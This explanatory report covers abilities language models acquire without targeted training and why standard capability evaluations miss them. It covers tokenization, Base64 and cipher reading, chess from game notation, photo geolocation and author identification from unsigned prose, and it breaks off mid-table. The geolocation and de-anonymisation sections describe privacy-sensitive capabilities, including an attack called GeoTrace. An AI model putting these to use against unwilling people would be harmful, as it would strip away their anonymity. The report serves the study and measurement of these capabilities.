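# Abilities Language Models Acquire Without Being Trained for Them, and Why Evaluations Miss Them

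## Training, tokens and what "not trained for" means

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do many things that their developers never set out to teach. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could read sentences with the letters of every word shuffled. Other models can read text that is split into single characters, written in a simple cipher, or encoded in Base64, which email programs use for attachments.

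These abilities matter for safety because the tests that developers and governments use to look for dangerous skills can miss them. If a model has a skill that no tester thought to check, or shows it only when someone asks in an unusual way, the test will underestimate what the model can do.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x as a product of such predictions:

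p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the text, and the upright bar means "given". During training on real text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one hundredth. The error depends only on this probability, with no separate score for grammar, truth or translation.

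So at this stage developers hardly aim at any particular skill. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text, but the text was varied enough to contain natural demonstrations of many tasks. A page with a question and its answer is one such demonstration, and whatever helps to answer the question also helps to predict the page. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) describes this as indirect acquisition. Keeping track of what a character in a story knows, for example, helps to predict what the character will say next.

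Developers call this stage pre-training, and it produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that responds to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as instructions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as running the model's code to see whether it works. Some post-trained models, called reasoning models, also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help with ciphers because the model can work through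 a message letter by letter instead of having to produce the solution at once.

In post-training, developers choose specific skills to train. An ability that nobody aimed at in one model can therefore be trained deliberately in the next, and outsiders may not hear of the change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models. Without that information, the claim that developers did not aim at a skill often rests on the developers' word.

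### How text becomes tokens

Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, an older compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation to handle rare words. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a back-up dictionary for anything else.

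The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, fuses the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. The developer decides how many times to repeat this. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy case with just four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". With a dot for the end of a word, the first four merges are:

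- r + · → r·
- l + o → lo
- lo + w → low
- e + r· → er·

The tokenizer can also handle "lower", which is not among the four words. It splits the word into l, o, w, e, r and the end mark, then applies the merges in the same order. This produces two tokens, "low" and "er·", both of which occur in the four words.

GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so it can represent any string. Its finished vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Common English words become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several.

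Because the merges and their order are fixed, the same text always gives the same tokens, called its standard (or "canonical") tokenization. Merges also do not cross the spaces between words, so, as *Broken Tokens* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out, a given word between spaces is always split the same way. Tokenization partly hides spelling from the model, because a common word arrives as a single number that identifies a vocabulary entry but does not reveal its letters.

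Other divisions of the same text are possible, since the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces. Zheng and colleagues use the word "cat" with the space before it. The standard tokenization is one token, but a space plus "cat" would spell the same thing, and so would a space plus "c" plus "at". A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which one can cut or leave alone, which gives up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions if every piece is in the vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the valid tokenizations of a text x as

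T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x }

where V* is the set of all finite token sequences and "decode" turns tokens back into text. One member of T(x) is the standard tokenization, and every other member is a non-standard tokenization. Models train almost exclusively on the standard one. The "almost" covers cases such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers, Zheng and colleagues note, randomly split some runs of punctuation during training.

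### One sentence in five forms

The table shows a proverb in plain English and in four altered forms. In the character version, a raised dot marks each cut and ␣ stands for a space.

| Form | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Plain | Many hands make light work. |
| Scrambled | Mnay hdnas mkae lghit wrok. |
| Split into characters | M·a·n·y·␣·h·a·n·d·s·␣·m·a·k·e·␣·l·i·g·h·t·␣·w·o·r·k·. |
| Shifted by 13 letters | Znal unaqf znxr yvtug jbex. |
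| Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu |

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the plain sentence into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. It has no single token for the scrambled word "hdnas", so it splits it into fragments of a few letters each. The fragments vary between tokenizers, but they have no particular connection with the token for "hands".

Splitting into characters gives 27 tokens and leaves the text exactly as it was. This is the only one of the four alterations that involves a non-standard tokenization. With scrambled, shifted or Base64 text the tokenizer does its ordinary job on extraordinary text. To split ordinary text into characters, an experimenter has to go around the tokenizer and feed the tokens in directly, which nobody can do by typing into a chat window. (Typing a space after each letter looks similar, but it makes a different text.)

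The fourth line uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. This number is called the key. Applying a shift of 13, known as ROT13, twice restores the original text because the alphabet has 26 letters. The tokens are fragments again, but some of the sentence's structure survives because the spaces stay in place and every "a" has become an "n".

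Base64 has no key. It is a public rule for writing any data in 64 safe characters, and it works on bits. Take the first three letters of the proverb, "Man". Computers store them as the numbers 77, 97 and 110, or in eight binary digits each:

01001101 01100001 01101110

Base64 encoding joins the 24 binary digits and splits them into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which corresponds to a character in the Base64 alphabet (capital letters, lowercase letters, digits, then + and /).

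| Six bits | 010011 | 010110 | 000101 | 101110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | 22 | 5 | 46 |
| Character | T | W | F | u |

So "Man" becomes "TWFu", and the 27 characters of the sentence become 36. The spaces are encoded too, so the tokenizer's fragments can cross the boundaries between the original words. A word can also be encoded in more than one way, so a list with one code per word would not be enough to read Base64. In the proverb, "light" with the space before it becomes "IGxpZ2h0", but a text that opens with "light work" begins "bGlnaHQg", because the letters fall differently into groups of three.

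### Three meanings of "not trained for"

When people say that nobody trained a model to do something, they can mean at least three things. They may mean that the ability was unplanned (the developers did not aim for it), unseen (the training data held no examples of it), or untested (nobody had checked for it, so its discovery came as a surprise). These claims are independent, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

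GPT-2's ability to translate French was unplanned, but its training data did contain examples. OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English web pages from the data. When Radford and colleagues tested the model on translation from French into English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that also learned without paired translations scored 33.5, but GPT-2 beat several older ones, which surprised the researchers. They then ran a language detector over the data and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in four thousand. English pages in the collection also quoted French phrases alongside their meanings. OpenAI had hoped that varied text would teach the model many tasks, but removing non-English pages should have made this one harder to learn.

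The encodings above differ in the same way. Base64 is all over the web, mostly as images embedded in pages, so models see it in training, though their developers may not have planned for them to read it. Ordinary English split into single-character tokens is much closer to unseen, since the tokenizer never produces it.

Published accounts sometimes mix these claims. Nolfi measures abilities against the training objective, so every ability except predicting the next word, even grammar, counts as one the model was not directly trained for. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes tasks that models "were not directly trained to do", but its leading example is about unseen answers. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a GPT model a program for computing the 83rd Fibonacci number, and the model produced the right result without running the program on a computer. When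 he asked for the number directly, the model got it wrong. That is decent evidence that the model was not reciting the answer from memory, but the training data may still have included worked examples of such programs, since Fibonacci programs are common in coding lessons.

This report uses "unplanned ability" for something a model can do that its developers did not aim for in training, whether or not the data happened to include examples. It uses "unseen" or "untested" where a source means that instead.

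### Capability evaluations and the standard format

A capability evaluation tests how well a model performs certain tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists the choices involved in an evaluation: which questions to include, how to format the prompt, how to query the model and how to score its output. One common set of choices can be called the standard format. The question is in clean text, one fixed prompt introduces it, and the model has one fixed way of answering. A typical item is a science question in correct English with four options, where a grading program accepts a single letter as the answer.

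Fixing all this makes scores comparable across models, but it also means that each score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science insists on identical scoring but is less strict about identical prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. In an early example, Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 summarise news articles, adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after each article as a hint. GPT-2 scored 21.4 on a scale that measures overlap with human summaries, just above the 21.0 from picking three sentences at random. Without the hint it scored 15.0, and a tester who had left the hint out would have concluded that the model could not summarise at all.

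Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the search for a model's best performance. Too little elicitation leaves abilities undetected, and a prompt tuned too closely to the test can make the model look more capable than it is. Training data that includes the test questions, or even just their format, can also inflate its results.

Automatic grading further narrows what evaluations cover, because it favours skills that a machine can easily mark. The US standards institute NIST accepts in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose, and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short. That is a sensible use, but a test made of clean English questions would not show whether a model can read Base64.

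### What each kind of evidence can show

A user's report can establish that a model did something once, but it rarely gives a failure rate, and the user seldom knows what was in the training data. Familiar text can be especially misleading. For example, "Many hands make light work" is a proverb and a stock example in explanations of Base64, so a model that appears to decode it may only be recognising the encoded string.

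Controlled experiments deal with both problems when they give the same model the same new questions in plain and altered form. The drop in score then measures how much the alteration hurts performance. Finding out whether an ability was unseen in training, however, requires searching the training data, which few developers publish. Studies of a model's internals can help determine how it arrives at an answer, for instance whether it converts scrambled words into something like their ordinary form.

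Researchers have proposed theories of why training on one task yields skill at another. Explaining an ability after it has been found is easy, so a theory is more convincing if it predicts in advance which abilities will appear, or at what model size. Researchers who study testing keep the model the same and vary the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. Because the model's abilities have not changed, the size of any change in score indicates how far off the original test was.

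## Reports of abilities found after release

A new model reaches millions of people within days, and some of them try things that no test includes. Since 2023, users have found that language models could play chess, work out where someone took a photograph, name the writer of an unsigned text and solve centuries-old ciphers. Careful measurements usually came after the anecdotes, if at all. Chess is the oldest of these cases, and enough people investigated it to show what the first reports had missed.

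### Chess from game notation

In September 2023 a Twitter user reported that OpenAI's new gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess at a rating of about 1800. The user had earlier tried the chat models and reported that GPT models could not play chess. The new model was a text-completion model, which continues a text instead of replying to it.

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format in which a game might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". The first entry means White moved a pawn to e4 and Black answered with a pawn to e5. A user can paste in the moves so far, and the completion model adds the next one much as it would add the next word to a news story. The model never sees a board, so to keep its moves legal over a whole game, it has to work out where the pieces stand from the list of moves.

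A rating of 1800 is strong for an amateur. One user put it at around the 79th percentile of players on Lichess, a free chess site. Such ratings follow the Elo system, which turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

Here R is the player's rating and R′ is the opponent's. A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 0.76 per game, and one rated 400 points above should score about 0.91.

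Others soon repeated the result on a larger scale. One user wrote code that made the model play 150 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, and 30 against GPT-4. Of the model's roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. *Debunking the Chessboard* added hundreds of games with varied prompts and engine strengths, and estimated the model's rating at around 1750. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player who lost to the model, connected it to Lichess so that anyone could challenge it. One of his coworkers beat it. Carlini thought it played like a human, building up a strong position and then trying a mating attack that the position did not support.

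The chat models did much worse at chess with similar prompts. This was partly because of how people asked, though at first it looked like a difference in ability. One user sent ChatGPT, which then ran on a GPT-3.5 chat model, the full list of moves at every turn and asked for the next move without an explanation. With this method, ChatGPT reached a rating of 1402 over 19 games on Chess.com.

In November 2024 the blogger dynomight had 13 models play chess against Stockfish at its lowest level and found gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct far ahead of the others. Willison (2024) describes dynomight's follow-up experiments with prompts, in which just three examples of a position with a valid reply greatly improved play. Having the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving a new one also helped. This puts the game record directly before the new move, as in a PGN file.

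### What the first chess reports could not settle

A model that plays dozens of legal moves in a row and beats a decent opponent can play chess. It could not do this by luck, because almost any random string of text is an illegal move. One well-documented game is therefore enough to prove the ability exists, and one such game overturned earlier reports that GPT models could not play. Those reports were honest but came from testing the wrong model in the wrong format.

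Posted games don't show how often the model succeeds, because people post the ones that surprise them. Suppose a model wins one game in a hundred against opponents of a certain strength. If 300 people each play it once, the chance that it beats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Someone who loses is likely to post the game, while those who win have little reason to. The public record would be the same, one impressive game, if the model won nine times out of ten.

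Someone tested a model's chess over 180 games, enough to reveal errors that a single game could easily miss. If 99.7% of the 8,000 moves were legal, about 24 were illegal, so up to one game in seven or eight contained a move that a human player would have to take back. Someone who tried only three games would have seen no illegal move about two times in three. Few of the abilities that users report are tested 180 times.

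The second gap in the early reports concerned training data. In December 2023 OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper about supervising strong models with weaker ones. Willison quotes a passage from its appendix on chess puzzles, in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in PGN format. OpenAI kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher.

The training data included chess games in the format that worked best, so the chess case doesn't show a model acquiring an ability without examples. The ability may also have been partly planned. Somebody at OpenAI chose the games by the strength of the players, which suggests some interest in how well a model learns chess. However, the disclosure is about GPT-4, and it is only a guess that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same games. The guess is natural because that model's rating was so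 close to the cut-off used to choose the games, but that could be a coincidence.

Users could not have discovered any of this by playing. A long game soon reaches positions that no one has recorded, so good play late in a game shows that the model isn't reciting a known game, but it may still have trained on many other games. The training data alone cannot explain the pattern, because GPT-4 was also trained on the chess games and its chat version still played worse than the completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight considered several explanations, including that instruction training damages chess skill and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more games. Willison favoured the data as the explanation, noting that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess.

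The user's prompt also contributes to the result, which is easy to overlook. The model still chooses its own moves when the prompt includes three examples, so the examples are not cheating. But someone who types only "let's play chess" may get much weaker play than the rating suggests.

### Locating photographs

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that accepts images, in April 2025. Users soon noticed that it was good at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a street scene and mark on a map where they think it is. But the model may have had an easier way to find the answer. Cameras often store coordinates in the image file (in its EXIF data), a photograph may already be online with a caption, and a chat service can estimate where its user is.

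Alexander (2025) guarded against these possibilities in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He used one picture from Google Street View and four old personal photographs that had never been online. He took screenshots of the pictures, pasted them into a drawing program and saved them again to clear any data stored in the files. He also flipped every picture left to right to make it harder to match with Street View. Only one of the places was within a thousand miles of his location at the time.

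Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player just short of the game's top division, over five rounds. The model had the better guess in only two rounds, but those two guesses were close enough to give it the higher total score. Patterson then put false coordinates in the image files and reminded o3 to read them. In one case they pointed to a suburb of Bangkok, and o3 rejected them because the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes.

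Patterson also found that o3 searched the web during a round set in Austria and came across a site that named the town, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. The model remained very capable in rounds without a search. After about 20 rounds, Patterson judged it comparable to players of the Master I rank or better. That is a careful conclusion for a hobby project, though 20 rounds is a small sample.

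Other people got less accurate results. Alexander (2025), in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, quotes a reader who tried five photographs. o3 located one exactly, named the right country for another, placed two in the wrong part of the Mediterranean and put the last on the wrong continent even after a hint. One photograph showed a French square with a shop sign partly hidden in two places. A human would have read the name at once, but o3 took over five minutes to find the exact spot.

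The prompt mattered here too. Many testers used a very long set of instructions that the journalist Kelsey Piper had written for the game. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, noted that o3 plays much worse without them. The model would probably fail if given a hard photograph and a one-line question.

Researchers have since replaced some of these anecdotes with rates. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test on 50 private selfies in which o3 was significantly more accurate than people without special training. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested an attack called GeoTrace on two commercial models, neither of which is its developer's strongest. The table gives the share of images each model placed within a certain distance of the true location, and the size of the errors.

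| Model | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,500 km | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 67% | 87% | 29 km | 1,321 km |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58% | 79% | 95% | 9 km | 521 km |

Gemini-3-Flash's median error is 9 km, so half of its guesses were at least that close, which is roughly the right town. The mean error is more than fifty times larger because a few guesses were on the wrong side of the world. Both the enthusiasts and the disappointed readers of 2025 could have been describing a model like this. If 58% of guesses are within 25 km, someone who tries five photographs of similar difficulty has about a 7% chance of getting all five within that distance and a 1% chance of getting none. If a hundred people tried five each, about seven would get all five, and they would be the most likely to post their results.

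One user thought OpenAI had trained o3 to guess where photographs were taken, after sending it landscape photographs with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken". In three of five trials, o3 tried to guess the place. A second user got the same result with the same pictures, but o3 did not try to guess in any of five trials when the words were "Here is a picture". The second user also saw similar behaviour in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. In ordinary writing, "This picture was taken" is usually followed by a place or a date, so a model could pick up the habit from predicting text. That weakens the argument that o3 was specially trained on GeoGuessr, but does not rule it out.

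### Naming the author of unsigned prose

Scholars have long used writing style to attribute disputed texts, usually by comparing them with samples from a short list of candidates. In April 2026 users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could sometimes name a writer without being given candidates or samples. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes the best known of these tests. Piper routinely gives new models some of her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. Given 125 words about a Ukrainian television series, Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

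Piper checked whether the model had learned her name from her account. She had switched off the memory feature and used the private mode, and she got the same answer through the developer API, as did a friend on his own computer. She also tried writing outside her usual subjects, since the opening of a political column rules out many possible authors. Opus 4.7 identified her from a school progress report, a film review and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. It also identified her from her college application essay, written 15 years earlier, although she points out that the essay was about competitive debating, which she has mentioned in public.

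Unlike most people who post such results, Piper also looked for failures. The model could not identify texts by her friends who publish little under their own names. Given messages from a private chat group, it wrongly named other members of the group, which suggests that friends pick up one another's writing habits. Its explanations did not show how it identified authors. It justified one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists, members of a charity movement that Piper writes about, famously love the film under review, which Piper doubts.

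Several writers repeated the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 identified from 1,441 words of one unpublished work, 1,132 words of an unfinished science fiction novel and as few as 124 words of a eulogy. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) is more telling because Stevens is a minor blogger. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and used the private mode. The model answered that it had no information about him, then reliably named him from his writing. Stevens later got the same result from the text of his custom instructions, after removing his location and his most recognisable preferences.

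Stevens was right to clear his settings, because a user's preferences can affect the model's guesses. A reader who commented on Piper's article could not repeat her result at first, then noticed that most of the model's guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own preferences. After the reader removed the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

Another commenter raised a more serious objection, suspecting that the model had read about Piper's guessing games and therefore tried her name first. One user's test gives this some support. He pasted in a popular post from his own blog, and the model confidently attributed it to Kelsey Piper. If a model gives her name for many essays of a certain kind, its correct answers about her drafts are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging them would require knowing how often it names Piper when someone else is the author. The successes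 with McArdle and Stevens are harder to explain this way, but they too come from people who chose to write about them. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* collects many such reports alongside research papers. Judging by their titles, most of the reports describe a model recognising someone.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often models can identify the writer of an anonymous text. The models received a single text and a simple prompt, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

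The conference reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them, but it did need to have seen other writing by the same people. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the pre-training data and on how much reasoning the model did. A model's answer when asked how familiar it was with a person predicted whether it could recognise that person's prose. This fits Piper's failed attempts with friends who had not published. The 55% therefore applies to people who publish research and the 69% to people who post more than once a day, and neither figure would carry over to the general public.

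Anthropic probably did not intend the model to have this ability. When Piper submitted her college essay, she needed a stronger prompt to overcome the model's tendency to refuse to identify a student, as one would expect if Anthropic had trained it to protect people's privacy. The training evidently affected how readily the model names people more than its ability to identify them.

### Historical ciphers in autumn 2026

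In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of ciphers that nobody had solved before. In tests with photographs and prose, the answer may have been in the model's training data. That is much less likely with an unsolved cipher, and the solution can often be verified without outside evidence.

According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809. He gave the model one prompt and one image, and it finished six hours later. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, who governed Italy for him, had written to Marshal Marmont on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. The letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops.

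Church did not believe the result at first, since models often produce false claims of success. He was persuaded because anyone can test the proposed key by applying it to the letter. He told Live Science that a wrong key had "essentially zero chance" of producing coherent text that also fits the history. This is a good argument for a message of this length. If a cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, about thirty letters of English usually have only one sensible reading. A cipher with more symbols needs more text, but two dozen lines give a lot to check.

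*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, adds that Church spent some evenings going over the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify it. Tomokiyo is a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved ciphers. Church had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He thought the model's main contribution was persistence. Known methods would have worked on the letter, but they could have taken weeks, and historians had more important problems to solve.

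In other cases, the person did more of the work. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes how Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, deciphered five messages that a German agent named Walter Koehler had sent in February 1944. Bozbulut found a similar message in the archives of the US Coast Guard. He and several models, including GPT-6 Astra, compared the texts and worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. It is hard to say how far the models would have got without the message from the archives.

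Published material can help in a similar way. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports a solution to a German radio message encrypted with the ADFGVX cipher. This cipher replaces each letter or digit with two of the letters A, D, F, G, V and X, which mark its row and column in a grid built from a key word. The solution was new, but a list of known keys for the cipher was already online, and trying known keys is much easier than starting from nothing.

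One solution from that autumn is disputed. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, which he thought fitted the models' strength at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. The claim came from someone at Vals AI who had spent months trying to get other frontier models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. The prompt for Fable 5.1 included encouragement, a suggestion to read about the model's own best results in mathematics, and an instruction to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

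That was a sensible precaution, but it may not have been enough. Readers of Schneier's post soon linked to a refutation. Commenters on Schneier on Security (2026) argued about whether the proposed rule yields the claimed message from the printed book of 1652. The solution assumed a shift of one page partway through, but a commenter reported that a complete copy in Glasgow had no missing or repeated page that would explain the shift. Adjustments like this, which Church's letter did not depend on, are dangerous in codebreaking because each one gives the solver another chance to turn nonsense into words.

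Tomokiyo told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. This is better evidence than a collection of success stories, because he had drawn up the list beforehand and the unsolved entries stay on it. It still does not give a success rate for any model, because nobody knows how many people tried each cipher, how often they failed or how much they helped the model. A cipher solved on the first attempt counts the same as one solved on the fiftieth. The Straits Times reports that Tomokiyo thinks some of the remaining ciphers could stay unsolved for years, because the models have too little related material to work with.

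## Experiments with scrambled and split text

Controlled experiments can provide the failure rates that user reports lack. Researchers have run many on scrambled text, in which the letters within each word are reordered, and on split text, in which the letters stay in order but are divided into different tokens.

### Letter puzzles for GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported early scores of this kind. OpenAI made five kinds of puzzle from the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters. In each puzzle, GPT-3 received a distorted word and had to produce the original. The table shows the percentage it solved with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with 100.

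| Puzzle | Example | None | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Scrambled except first and last letter | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Scrambled except first two and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Punctuation or spaces between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
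| Reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

OpenAI concluded from the rise that GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt. The examples may also simply have shown the model what the puzzle was. Either way, a tester who gave no examples would have recorded almost no ability.

Reversing a word is the easiest of the five tasks for a person with a pencil, but GPT-3 failed at it completely. Of the two kinds of anagram, it did better on the one that left more letters in place. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words each, so the tasks required information about how tokens are spelled. The anagrams also required a search for a word that fitted the letters.

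OpenAI chose these puzzles because the training data was unlikely to contain them. When it looked for overlaps, it mostly found trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", which is the same word when reversed. The ability was therefore unplanned, and the answers were probably not in the training data, although OpenAI could not be certain.

### GPT-4 and scrambled news

Three years later, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) tested whole sentences in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They took 418 sentences published in a weekly news quiz between 17 March and 4 August 2023. The version of GPT-4 they used was dated 14 March, so it could not have memorised them.

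The researchers scrambled the words in three ways. The mildest kept the first and last letters of each word in place, the next kept only the first, and the harshest scrambled all the letters. One harshly scrambled sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", and GPT-4 correctly restored the sentence, which reported that Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters Tournament.

The first task was to recover the original sentence. Cao and colleagues scored it with edit distance (ED), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes, summed over all sentences:

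recovery rate = (Σ ED(original, scrambled) − Σ ED(original, recovered)) / Σ ED(original, scrambled)

(The paper prints the two terms in the numerator in the opposite order, which would give every successful recovery a negative rate.) A harshly scrambled sentence was on average about 135 edits away from the original. GPT-4's version averaged 5.5 edits away, which gives a recovery rate of 1 − 5.5/135, or 96%. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for the five best models when the prompt contained no examples.

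| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | All letters moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4 | 70.5 | 18.6 |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7 | 58.3 | below 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71.3 | 42.5 | below 0 |

The models' scores were fairly close on the mildest scrambling but far apart on the harshest. GPT-4 stayed above 95% in all three columns. Its rate dipped to about 94% when Cao and colleagues scrambled only a fifth of the words, but this was because of how the rate is calculated. Those sentences started only 27 edits from the originals, so even the small error left in GPT-4's versions, less than two edits, lowered the rate noticeably.

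A rate below zero means the model's output was further from the original than the scrambled sentence was, so Llama-2-70b would have scored better by copying its input. It may have been unable to read the text, or it may only have failed to follow an unusual instruction. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the model answered a multiple-choice question about a scrambled sentence. The question and options were not scrambled.

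Some questions are easy to guess without the sentence, so they also ran a version that replaced the letters with random ones. GPT-4 still got 62.14% right, far more than the 25% that blind guessing among four options would give. Relative gain corrects for this:

relative gain = (scrambled accuracy − substituted accuracy) / (original accuracy − substituted accuracy)

GPT-4 scored 97.69% with the original sentences and 93.35% with every word harshly scrambled. Its relative gain is (93.35 − 62.14) / (97.69 − 62.14), or 87.8%. Dividing 93.35 by 97.69 would have given a higher figure, 96%. Llama-2-70b had a relative gain of 34%, so it could extract some information from sentences that it could not restore at all.

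GPT-4 also lost little accuracy when the question itself was scrambled. On algebra word problems, with unscrambled worked examples in the prompt, scrambling every word of the question lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Cao and colleagues could only guess why GPT-4 did so well. To test whether training on scrambled text could explain it, they trained Llama-2-13b further on Wikipedia text with some words scrambled. The model then achieved a positive recovery rate on harshly scrambled sentences and overtook Falcon-180b, which is about 14 times its size. Training on text with ordinary typing mistakes, such as swapped neighbouring letters, helped just as much with recovering sentences in which each word kept its first and last letters. Such mistakes are common on the web,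 so a model could learn from them to read text much more scrambled than any it saw in training. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-4's performance, but outsiders cannot check its training data.

Unfamiliar tokens do not seem to be the only reason models struggle with scrambled text. ByT5-xxl, an older model, takes raw bytes as input instead of using a tokenizer, so scrambling does not give it unfamiliar tokens. Its recovery rate was still below zero in every condition.

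### Later models

In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) rearranged the text of tasks and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of grade-school maths problems that each of five models solved without being shown examples.

| Model | Plain | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Each word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
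| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.0 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 79.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
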